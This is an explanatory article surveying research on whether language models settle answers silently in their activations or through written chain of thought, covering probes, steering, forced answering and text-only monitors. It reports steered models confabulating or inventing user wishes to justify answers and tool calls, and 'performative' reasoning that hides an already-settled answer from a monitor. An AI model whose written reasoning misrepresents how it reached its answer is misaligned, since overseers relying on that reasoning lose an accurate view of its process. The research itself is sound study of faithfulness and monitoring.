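# When a language model's answer is settled both silently and in its written reasoning

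## What does it mean for an answer to be settled twice?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Many such models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer a question. A model can reach its answer through these steps, as readers usually assume, but it can also compute the answer in its internal numbers without writing any steps. On an easy question it may do both. An answer is settled twice when both processes happen and either one alone would have produced it.

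In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three-digit addition problems such as 204 + 443 and told it to work stepwise. The model splits 443 into 400, 40 and 3, writes the partial sums 604, 644 and 647, and then outputs 647. Kang and colleagues chose problems of this size because the model may be able to solve them without any written steps. If it would output 647 immediately when asked, it is unclear what role the partial sums played in producing its final answer.

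### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones it receives. The numbers that the layers compute for each token are the model's activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

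Inside each layer, an operation called attention lets the calculation at one token use activations from earlier tokens, including those before the last sentence or step. When the model writes its answer, the question is still in the context, so attention can draw on it as directly as on the partial sums.

Probability notation makes the same point. Write *Z* for the question, *X* for the written reasoning and *Y* for the answer. Since the model writes from left to right,

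P(*X*, *Y* | *Z*) = P(*X* | *Z*) × P(*Y* | *Z*, *X*).

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) uses a factorisation of this kind to describe the chain of thought as a mediator between question and answer. But the last factor contains both *Z* and *X*, so the formula holds whether the reasoning carries everything that matters from the question to the answer, some of it, or none.

A language model can reach an answer by two routes. In the written route, the content of the written reasoning influences the final answer. In the silent route, computation inside the activations leads to an answer without passing through that content. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) makes much the same distinction between explicit reasoning, which a model puts into tokens, and implicit reasoning, which stays in its hidden activations.

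The silent route can continue after the writing starts. The model runs a forward pass for every token of reasoning, and it can use those passes for calculations that the words do not reflect. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment that replaced the written steps with placeholders and found that the deeper layers still encoded the missing steps. According to the survey, models also often run several lines of reasoning in parallel and use the tokens they have written as an external memory. This memory is useful because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. Once the model has written 604, the next pass can start from it.

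### Chain of thought and faithfulness

A language model produces a chain of thought by the same next-token prediction as any other text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the simplest way to elicit one, which is to ask for an explanation in the prompt. The model then opens with a phrase about going step by step and writes out the steps, and its accuracy improves significantly. Earlier researchers had trained models to write their steps on a "scratchpad". Developers now routinely train "reasoning models" to produce such text.

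Better accuracy with written steps shows that the steps help across many questions, but not that the model used them on a given question, especially one it could have answered without them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the researcher Weiyan Shi warns that chains of thought "may not be linked to the final output".

The missing property is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The partial sums for 204 + 443 are plausible because they are correct arithmetic in a sensible order, and they would be just as plausible if the model had never used them. Kang and colleagues compare this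 to a person who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 and writes out the working only because someone asked, so that the working justifies the answer but did not produce it.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, although the standard that written reasoning should meet is still disputed.

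### Five ways to reach 647

The two routes can combine in at least five ways. In the arrows below, "text" means the content of the written reasoning.

- *The text alone carries the answer.* Question → text → answer. The activations contain no usable total until the model has written 604, 644 and 647, and the answer comes from those numbers.
- *The text is bypassed.* Question → silent computation → answer, and separately question → text. The model computes 647 internally and outputs it. The partial sums have no influence on the answer, and it would be the same if they were wrong.
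- *An early answer shapes the text, which then yields the answer.* Question → early silent answer → text → answer. The model computes 647 at the outset, this steers the partial sums so that they arrive at 647, and the final output is a copy of the written total.
- *Both routes operate and each suffices.* Question → text → answer, and question → silent computation → answer. Take away either path and 647 still comes out.
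- *Each route contributes a part and neither suffices.* The arrows are the same, but both have to be there. The activations might supply the last digit and the rough size of the total, for instance, with the tens digit coming from the written 644.

Researchers call a model's reasoning post-hoc when the model writes it after the answer was already settled internally. The term describes timing, which doesn't determine whether the final answer depends on the written steps. The model may bypass those steps, or the early answer may influence the final answer through them. Steps are load-bearing if changing their content changes the answer, so a step can be both post-hoc and load-bearing.

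When both routes operate and either would be enough on its own, philosophers call it overdetermination, which they distinguish from preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would be enough to shatter it. If the rocks hit at the same time, they overdetermine the breakage. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's, which was an unused backup.

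In the addition example, preemption would mean that the model copies 647 from its text and would have computed the sum internally only if the text had been missing. The text could also be the backup. A backup gets no arrow in the diagram of what happened, so if the internal computation was only the backup, the answer came from the text alone.

The case where neither route is sufficient alone is different. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines Jane and Julie poisoning Bob. If each gives him a lethal dose, neither dose was necessary for his death. If each gives him half a lethal dose, neither was sufficient. Both women caused his death in either case. Mueller expects the half-dose pattern, or something close to it, to be the usual one in neural networks, because the effects of components that push towards the same output generally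 add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. As of 2024, Mueller knew of backup components in language models, which are a form of preemption, but of no documented case of simultaneous overdetermination. Kang and colleagues apply the term "overdetermination" to chains of thought because earlier experiments found that answers depend on both the original input and the reasoning, but this does not by itself show that either would have been enough alone.

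These distinctions matter because the standard test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of this idea to David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together, neither rock passes the test, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgements about them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have less freedom to set them aside. They mostly alter one component at a time, and Mueller argues that they therefore systematically miss redundant causes.

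### The causal graphs of Bao and colleagues

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, were among the first to sort chains of thought by causal structure. Their variables are the instruction *Z*, the chain of thought *X* and the answer *Y*, and they ask which arrows lead into *Y*. They call the causal chain *Z* → *X* → *Y* reasoning. If *Z* leads separately to *X* and to *Y*, with no arrow between them, they call it explaining, because the model writes a justification for an answer that does not depend on the written reasoning. If all three arrows are present, they call it a mixture. They largely set aside a fourth case, isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the chain of thought affects the answer.

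To test the arrow from reasoning to answer, they keep the instruction fixed, overwrite the reasoning and measure the average change in accuracy:

effect = E(*Y* | *Z*, do(*X*)) − E(*Y* | *Z*).

Here do(*X*) marks reasoning that the researchers have set by hand. On mathematical tasks, they either replace the numbers in the reasoning with random digits or insert perfect steps where a dataset supplies them. To test the arrow from instruction to answer, they keep the reasoning fixed and either paraphrase the instruction or add a hint that points to a wrong answer. They count an arrow as present if the resulting change is statistically significant. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on three tasks.

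| Task | Own reasoning | Random digits | Perfect steps | Misleading hint | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 22.8% | Explaining |
| School word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 74.6% | Reasoning |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0% | 63.8% | 41.2% | Mixture |

On addition, the written digits had little effect on the answers, while a hint outside the reasoning badly hurt accuracy. Word problems showed the opposite pattern. Multiplication counts as a mixture because a misleading hint cut accuracy significantly, from 64.2% to 48.8%, even when the model was given perfect steps. Across 24 model-task pairs, Bao and colleagues found ten mixtures, five cases of explaining, five of isolation and four of reasoning.

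*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) presented a related analysis in the same month. It divides the question's influence on the answer into a direct effect, measured by changing the question while keeping the reasoning fixed, and an indirect effect that runs through the reasoning. The result is two quantities, whereas Bao and colleagues assign a type.

Three variables are too few to separate the five structures. Because no variable stands for the silent answer, a causal chain covers both the case where the text alone carries the answer and the case where an early silent answer shapes the text. Bao and colleagues describe the chain as one in which beliefs about the answer come after the reasoning, but their interventions do not test that order. The mixture likewise covers both the case where either of two routes is enough to produce the answer and the case where each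 supplies only part of it. Isolation is the most awkward category because, if each route can make up for the loss of the other, disturbing them one at a time may change nothing. An overdetermined answer would then look like one with no cause among the variables.

The arrow from *Z* to *Y* is also not quite the same as the silent route. The researchers reworded the instruction or added a hint, but didn't change the question itself. If a hint changes the answer, something outside the written steps can affect it. But an unchanged answer is only weak evidence against a silent route, since the model could still be computing 647 directly from 204 and 443.

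*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on reasoning models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It writes a long passage of exploratory thinking, then a tidier worked solution. Putting random content in the worked solution cut its accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%, while GPT-4's fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%. The paper found a causal chain in five of six tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and in two of six for GPT-4. These classifications are not very stable, though. The 2024 paper classified GPT-4 on school word problems as a causal chain, and this one classified it as isolation.

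### Repetition within the text

Putting random content in DeepSeek-R1's long thinking passage had no significant effect on any of the six tasks, as long as the worked solution stayed in place. The passage may not have affected the model's answers. But the worked solution probably restates much of the passage, in which case the model could still get the spoiled information from the solution.

This redundancy is widespread. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested four interventions on single reasoning steps, including deletion, paraphrase and replacement with filler. In the vast majority of cases, no intervention on one step meaningfully affected whether the chain still led to the answer. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps. The chain for 204 + 443 is also redundant, on a small scale.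 It contains the total, 647, three times before the final output: as the last partial sum, in a concluding sentence, and in a reminder of what to output.

This kind of repetition involves only the written route. If a researcher corrupts one 647 and the model copies another, the answer still comes from the text, so the experiment gives no evidence about silent computation. For the answer to be settled both silently and in writing, the model's activations would have to produce 647 even if the reasoning contained no usable copy of it or of the partial sums.

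### Two findings that seem to conflict

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations. The answer is decodable if the probe does well above chance on examples outside its training set, and it often is decodable before the model has written any reasoning. Yet altering the written steps sometimes changes the answer. Suppose a probe finds 647 in the activations as soon as the question ends, but the same model outputs 747 after someone changes the written 644 to 744. The early 647 may have been only a tentative answer that the text could change. It may have been a real answer that could reach the output only through the text. Or computation that bypasses the text could have produced 647 on its own, if the altered text hadn't pushed the output toward 747. Without the edit, all three cases look the same, because the model writes its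 partial sums and outputs 647. What evidence could distinguish them, and in which of them do the partial sums explain the answer?

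## Can the answer be read from a model before it writes any reasoning?

On many questions with two possible answers, a simple probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* on five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. All five will reason in writing if asked, but they are not reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1.

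The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. In the anachronisms task, a model judges whether a sentence mixes historical periods, as when someone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. In social chemistry, it judges whether an action is acceptable, and in sports understanding, it judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible. In logical deduction, it gets a few clues about the order of three objects and judges whether a statement fits them. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

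### The difference-of-means probe

At the final colon of the prompt, the model has processed the whole question and written nothing. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at that token for 500 training questions per task, let the model reason and answer, and sorted the recordings by the answer it gave. Their probe is the difference between two averages. If *x*ᵢ is the list of activations for question *i* at some layer, then

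*w* = (average of *x*ᵢ where the model answered yes) − (average of *x*ᵢ where it answered no).

The list *w* gives a direction, leading from the typical "no" activations to the typical "yes" activations. For a question *j* outside the training set, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between that question's activations and *w*:

*s*ⱼ = (*x*ⱼ · *w*) / (|*x*ⱼ| × |*w*|).

A high score predicts "yes". The probe is fitted using only the two averages, so it could hardly compute the answers by itself. If it predicts them well, the activations already contain something closely correlated with the answer.

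Cox and colleagues measured the probe's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC at the best layer on 500 test questions per task.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social chemistry | Sports | Logical deduction |
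|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

On anachronisms and social chemistry, the probe's ranking is almost perfect, and it includes the questions the models got wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 87.0% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that detected the correct answer rather than the model's own would have misranked many of them.

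The scores are lowest on logical deduction, where written reasoning also helps most, raising average accuracy across the five models from 68.6% to 78.2%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write. But low scores don't consistently go with large gains from reasoning. Reasoning helps almost as much on sports, raising accuracy from 72.2% to 81.5%, yet the AUC there reaches 0.961. The pattern reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gains 24 points from reasoning and has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest. Gemma 2 2B is right on only about 62% of these questions, not far above chance. Its answers may depend partly on random token sampling, which no probe could predict.

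### Deleted reasoning and misleading reasoning

An answer that can be decoded from a model may still have no effect on what the model outputs, so Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning text. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model complete the sentence "So the best answer is:". This is a form of forced answering, in which the reasoning is cut short and the model must answer at once. In the other version, OpenAI's GPT-5 made small changes to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

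The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, first with the reasoning deleted and then with the misleading reasoning.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social chemistry | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 / 52 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 28 | 2 / 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 / 70 | 0 / 18 | 52 / 54 | 20 / 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 14 / 62 | 2 / 12 | 32 / 16 | 0 / 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 / 78 | 0 / 38 | 16 / 38 | 0 / 30 |
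| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 / 78 | 0 / 14 | 10 / 42 | 10 / 36 |

Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task, and both exceptions were on the sports task. Misleading reasoning changed more answers than deletion did in all but one pair. On the anachronisms task, it changed more than half of the answers for every model.

Deletion tests whether the silent route is enough for the model to reach its answer without the text, and for most of these questions it was. The misleading version tests whether the text can influence the answer, and it clearly can. These results are compatible because the model has only the question to work from in the first test, while in the second it also has an argument for the opposite answer, which it often follows. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn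 it. In the addition example, such a model would output 647 if it had written nothing, but 747 if the written sums led there.

Neither edit shows whether the original reasoning contributed anything when it agreed with the early answer. Because the misleading text gave the model false information it would not otherwise have had, its effect on the answer shows what written reasoning can do, which may be more than it did in the unedited run.

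The probe's AUC is a poor guide to how easily misleading text can change an answer. The probe is almost perfect on both anachronisms and social chemistry, yet misleading text changed 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms and only 10% to 38% on social chemistry. A low AUC also doesn't rule out that a model can reach its answer without written reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logical deduction answers without its reasoning, although the probe's AUC there was only 0.690. A model that has to answer at once can use all its layers to work out the answer, whereas the probe uses a single direction at a token where no answer is due yet. The prompt also still contained worked examples with their reasoning, which probably helped the model answer without writing its own.

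### Steering along the probe's direction

To find out whether the direction *w* influences the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations during generation to see whether behaviour changes. At the layer where the probe did best, they altered the activations at every token after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *w*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiments started from questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. The magnitude of *α* increased in steps of 2, stopping at 20 or when the output became too garbled to contain an answer.

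A hard enough push in any direction might change a model's answers just by garbling its reasoning, so Cox and colleagues also steered along random directions of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it, as a baseline. Steering along *w* changed the answer in over half of cases, and did so more often than steering along the random directions for every model and task. That rate means little without the baseline, since a model reduced to guessing between two answers will also be wrong half the time, and the random directions did approach 50% at high strengths. The gap between *w* and the random directions was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

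The steered models also wrote different reasoning. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them, to find two kinds of failure. They call the first confabulation, where the model states false premises that support the steered answer. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, when steered to approve of "telling on people", equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. They call the second non-entailment, where the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B, when steered towards "no", wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

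The two failures suggest different causal structures. Confabulation would be expected if an early answer shapes the text and the text then yields the final answer. In non-entailment, it seems more likely that the answer bypasses the text, because the text still supports a different answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes confabulation in three model families. Before these models write any reasoning, their activations at the end of each answer option encode how likely that option is to be correct. Steering those activations made the models write false support for the option the researchers chose.

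In Cox and colleagues' experiment, however, the most common failure combined confabulation with non-entailment. In a random sample of 200 steered outputs, the judge found 47 cases of confabulation, 40 of non-entailment and 108 in which the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is a sign of intact reasoning, since the model has to choose falsehoods that fit the conclusion, but that argument applies to only about a quarter of the sample. The judge also gave the same label on a second pass in only 81.5% of cases.

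Cox and colleagues caution that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the words "yes" or "no" rather than changing an early answer that persisted through the reasoning. Non-entailment would occur in both cases. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would distinguish the two explanations, but they leave that experiment to others. They conclude only that *w* is available before the reasoning and influences the answer, and they take no position on whether steering alters the process by which a model commits early.

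The direction may also represent something more general than an answer. When Cox and colleagues looked up which words *w* makes more likely, many were gibberish, but "impossible" came up for three models on anachronisms, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" came up on social chemistry. They suggest that the model represents a general judgement, such as implausibility, which amounts to an answer in the context of a particular question.

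### Two definitions of post-hoc reasoning

Researchers disagree about when an answer counts as settled in advance. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning "produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed". An earlier forum post about the experiments of Cox and colleagues used a causal definition, in which the model computes an answer before its chain of thought and this early answer influences the final one.

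Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. Suppose a model computes 647 as soon as the question ends but takes its final 647 entirely from the partial sums. If the final answer was bound to be 647 anyway, this is post-hoc reasoning under Lanham and colleagues' definition but not under the causal one, because the early answer had no influence. Now suppose the early 647 does influence the output, but an error in the written sums could have changed the final answer. This is post-hoc reasoning under the causal definition but not under Lanham and colleagues', because the conclusion wasn't guaranteed.

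The anachronism results look like the second case, so the choice of test matters. Lanham and colleagues test for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and by inserting mistakes. On anachronisms, deleting the reasoning would suggest that it was post-hoc, but supplying misleading reasoning would suggest that it wasn't. Lanham and colleagues also warn against reading too much into either result, because post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

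### Reasoning models and the decision to call a tool

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other tasks it was considerably lower than for the five ordinary models. Steering changed barely more answers than the random baseline, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models work out their answers largely in the chain of thought, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, but they acknowledge that their steering method may be too weak for such models.

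Other reasoning models show early signals that researchers can steer, at least for a different kind of choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model will call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service) or reply without one. The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

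The probes' AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered. By the end, a probe matched the model's decision almost perfectly, and the probe from before the reasoning agreed with it more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

Part of the early signal may come from the request itself. Some requests in When2Call include no tools, and a probe could pick up on that even if the model had not decided anything. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines similar doubts about what probes detect.

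Steering gives firmer evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between two averages, as Cox and colleagues did. They tested it on 100 held-out requests for each combination of model, set and direction of push. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and request set | Tool calls added | Tool calls dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
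| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B therefore does not extend to all reasoning models, and the technique may have caused it. GPT-OSS uses only some of its components for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different method, but their probes predicted its tool calls before it began to reason.

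Qwen3-4B can also run with its reasoning switched off, and steering then had less effect. On When2Call, the strongest steering added tool calls in 29% of cases without reasoning, compared with 62% with it. If the reasoning acted as a check on the early decision, steering would be expected to have more effect without it. The steered decision may affect the answer partly through the written reasoning. But a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference regardless of the reasoning's content.

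In its reasoning, the model often gave grounds for the steered decision. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering added for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes. In one example, a user asks the model to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play music. With steering, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the prompt and the output, so the steering may have acted directly on the final decision. The results of Cox and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

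### Forecasts with open-ended answers

A yes-or-no answer is easy to anticipate because there are only two options, and both are in the prompt. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied questions about future events that call for a name, a place or some other short answer. They used forced answering on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model specialised in such forecasts. They inserted an empty reasoning block after the question, so that the model had to answer immediately, and compared its answer with the most common answer from ten runs with full reasoning.

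The forced answer matched the answer given after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two further sets. With so many possible answers, chance would rarely produce a match. The model also stated nearly the same confidence in its forecast with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ordering). Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and left it unchanged in 72%.

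Runs with full reasoning also disagree with one another, so the reasoning does not explain all of the remaining third of the questions. In a smaller model from the same family, the most common answer to a question appeared in 66% of runs at the least random setting, and in a smaller share as randomness increased. A single run with reasoning would therefore often miss the most common answer too.

Sarfati and colleagues also used forced answers to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. A single forced pass gives probabilities for several candidate answers. If these were concentrated on one candidate, the model answered at once, and otherwise it reasoned as usual. This reduced token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy, so accuracy did not depend on written reasoning for the questions where the model skipped it. Forced answering cannot show whether the model would have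 used the reasoning if it had written it.

They used probes to predict whether the forecast would turn out to be correct, not what the forecast would be. On the smaller model, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of about 0.76. Activations can contain information about a model's chances of being right without containing an early answer.

### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely corrects

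In the forecasts, reasoning mostly confirmed what the model would have said anyway, right or wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) examined a case in which the early answer is plainly wrong, using the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo asked Qwen3-8B this 210 times, with various instructions and with reasoning switched on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other 6 runs. Even when the instructions mentioned that the car was parked in the user's driveway, it recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs.

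Reasoning helped a little, since nine of the ten correct answers came from runs that included it. It had seemed to help much more in a first round, until Jo noticed that a length limit had cut off many of the runs before they finished. When allowed to finish, most of those runs also answered "walk".

Jo looked for the answer in Qwen3-8B's activations using an activation oracle, a language model that answers plain-English questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. It also reported "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that Qwen3-8B favored walking by default and that something late in the run occasionally overrode this.

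These results are weaker evidence of an answer existing before any reasoning than the paper's title suggests. In the runs with reasoning, the model had already written a good deal before it reached its recommendation. At the very start of the response, the oracle output "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation. Just before the recommendation, it did so in 10 of 16, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the sample is too small to tell whether the answer formed early or gradually.

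The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. As a check, Jo applied it to activations that included the stated recommendation. It answered correctly in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. If an instrument like this finds no early answer, the wording of the question may be the reason.

### Cases where probes found no early answer

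Some early experiments on small models found almost no sign of the answer in advance. One researcher trained linear probes on five Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict which of three options the model would choose on simple arithmetic questions. The probes did hardly better than chance for most of the chain of thought and succeeded only near the end, when the model was writing out the result.

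Size does not explain the difference, because Cox and colleagues' models fall within the same range. The type of question probably explains more of it. Every Qwen1.5 model got fewer than half of the arithmetic questions right without written reasoning, and all but the smallest got more than three quarters right with it. A probe cannot find an early answer if the model cannot reach the answer silently. Other researchers have also found that models compute the answer only as they write the steps in controlled arithmetic tasks. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* also reports less post-hoc reasoning on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

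This explanation does not account for why the probes on the Qwen1.5 models also failed on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. Written reasoning barely improves accuracy on these questions, so a silent answer should have been available. The probes may have missed it because they predicted the letter of the chosen option from a single middle layer, whereas Cox and colleagues searched every layer and predicted the meaning of the answer, "yes" or "no", with the letters shuffled.

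## How early does the answer become readable while the reasoning is being written?

An answer that no probe can find at the end of the question may become readable after the model has written a few sentences. How soon this happens depends on the question, the model and the method of reading. An answer found before the reasoning begins must have been computed silently, but one found partway through is harder to interpret because the model could also have derived it from the text it has written so far.

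### Three ways to read an unfinished chain of thought

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

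At successive points in each text, they tried to predict the model's eventual choice in three ways:

- *A probe* used the model's activations up to that point.
- *Forced answering* cut the reasoning there and made the model choose an option.
- *A monitor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the question and the text so far. Its instructions were to infer where the text was heading without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

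If the probe and forced answering predict the choice well before the monitor does, the model has an answer available that its text has not revealed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, text that reads as deliberation while the model is already internally confident of its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's summary of the study, the researchers add that "performative" does not imply deception.

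The probes of Cox and colleagues read a single token at a fixed place, the end of the prompt. A probe that has to work anywhere in a long text has a harder task, because most tokens carry little information about the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a general formula for such probes. In a simple version, if *x*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, the score for an answer option is

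score = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (*v* · *x*ⱼ), where *w*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *x*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *x*ᵢ).

The probe learns the lists *q* and *v* in training. *q* sets how much weight each token gets. Each option has its own *v*, which sets how strongly a token's activations count towards that option. The weights add up to 1, so a few informative tokens can outweigh thousands of uninformative ones.

On MMLU questions outside the training set, the best attention probe predicted R1's choice with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. A linear probe on single tokens was only 31.9% accurate, little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues infer that only some tokens' activations contain R1's answer, so a probe has to find those tokens.

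A more powerful probe might work out some answers by itself. As a check, an identical probe was trained on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This is a weak control because training on random labels could not teach any probe to predict real answers. The similar results from forced answering, which needs no probe, are more reassuring.

### The performativity rate

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided each text into stretches of 5% and compared how fast the accuracy of two methods rose:

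performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

A rate near 0 means the two accuracies rise together. If the monitor catches up steadily, a rate of 0.417 means the gap between its accuracy and the probe's shrinks by about 42 percentage points over the whole text. The table also gives the rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
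|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

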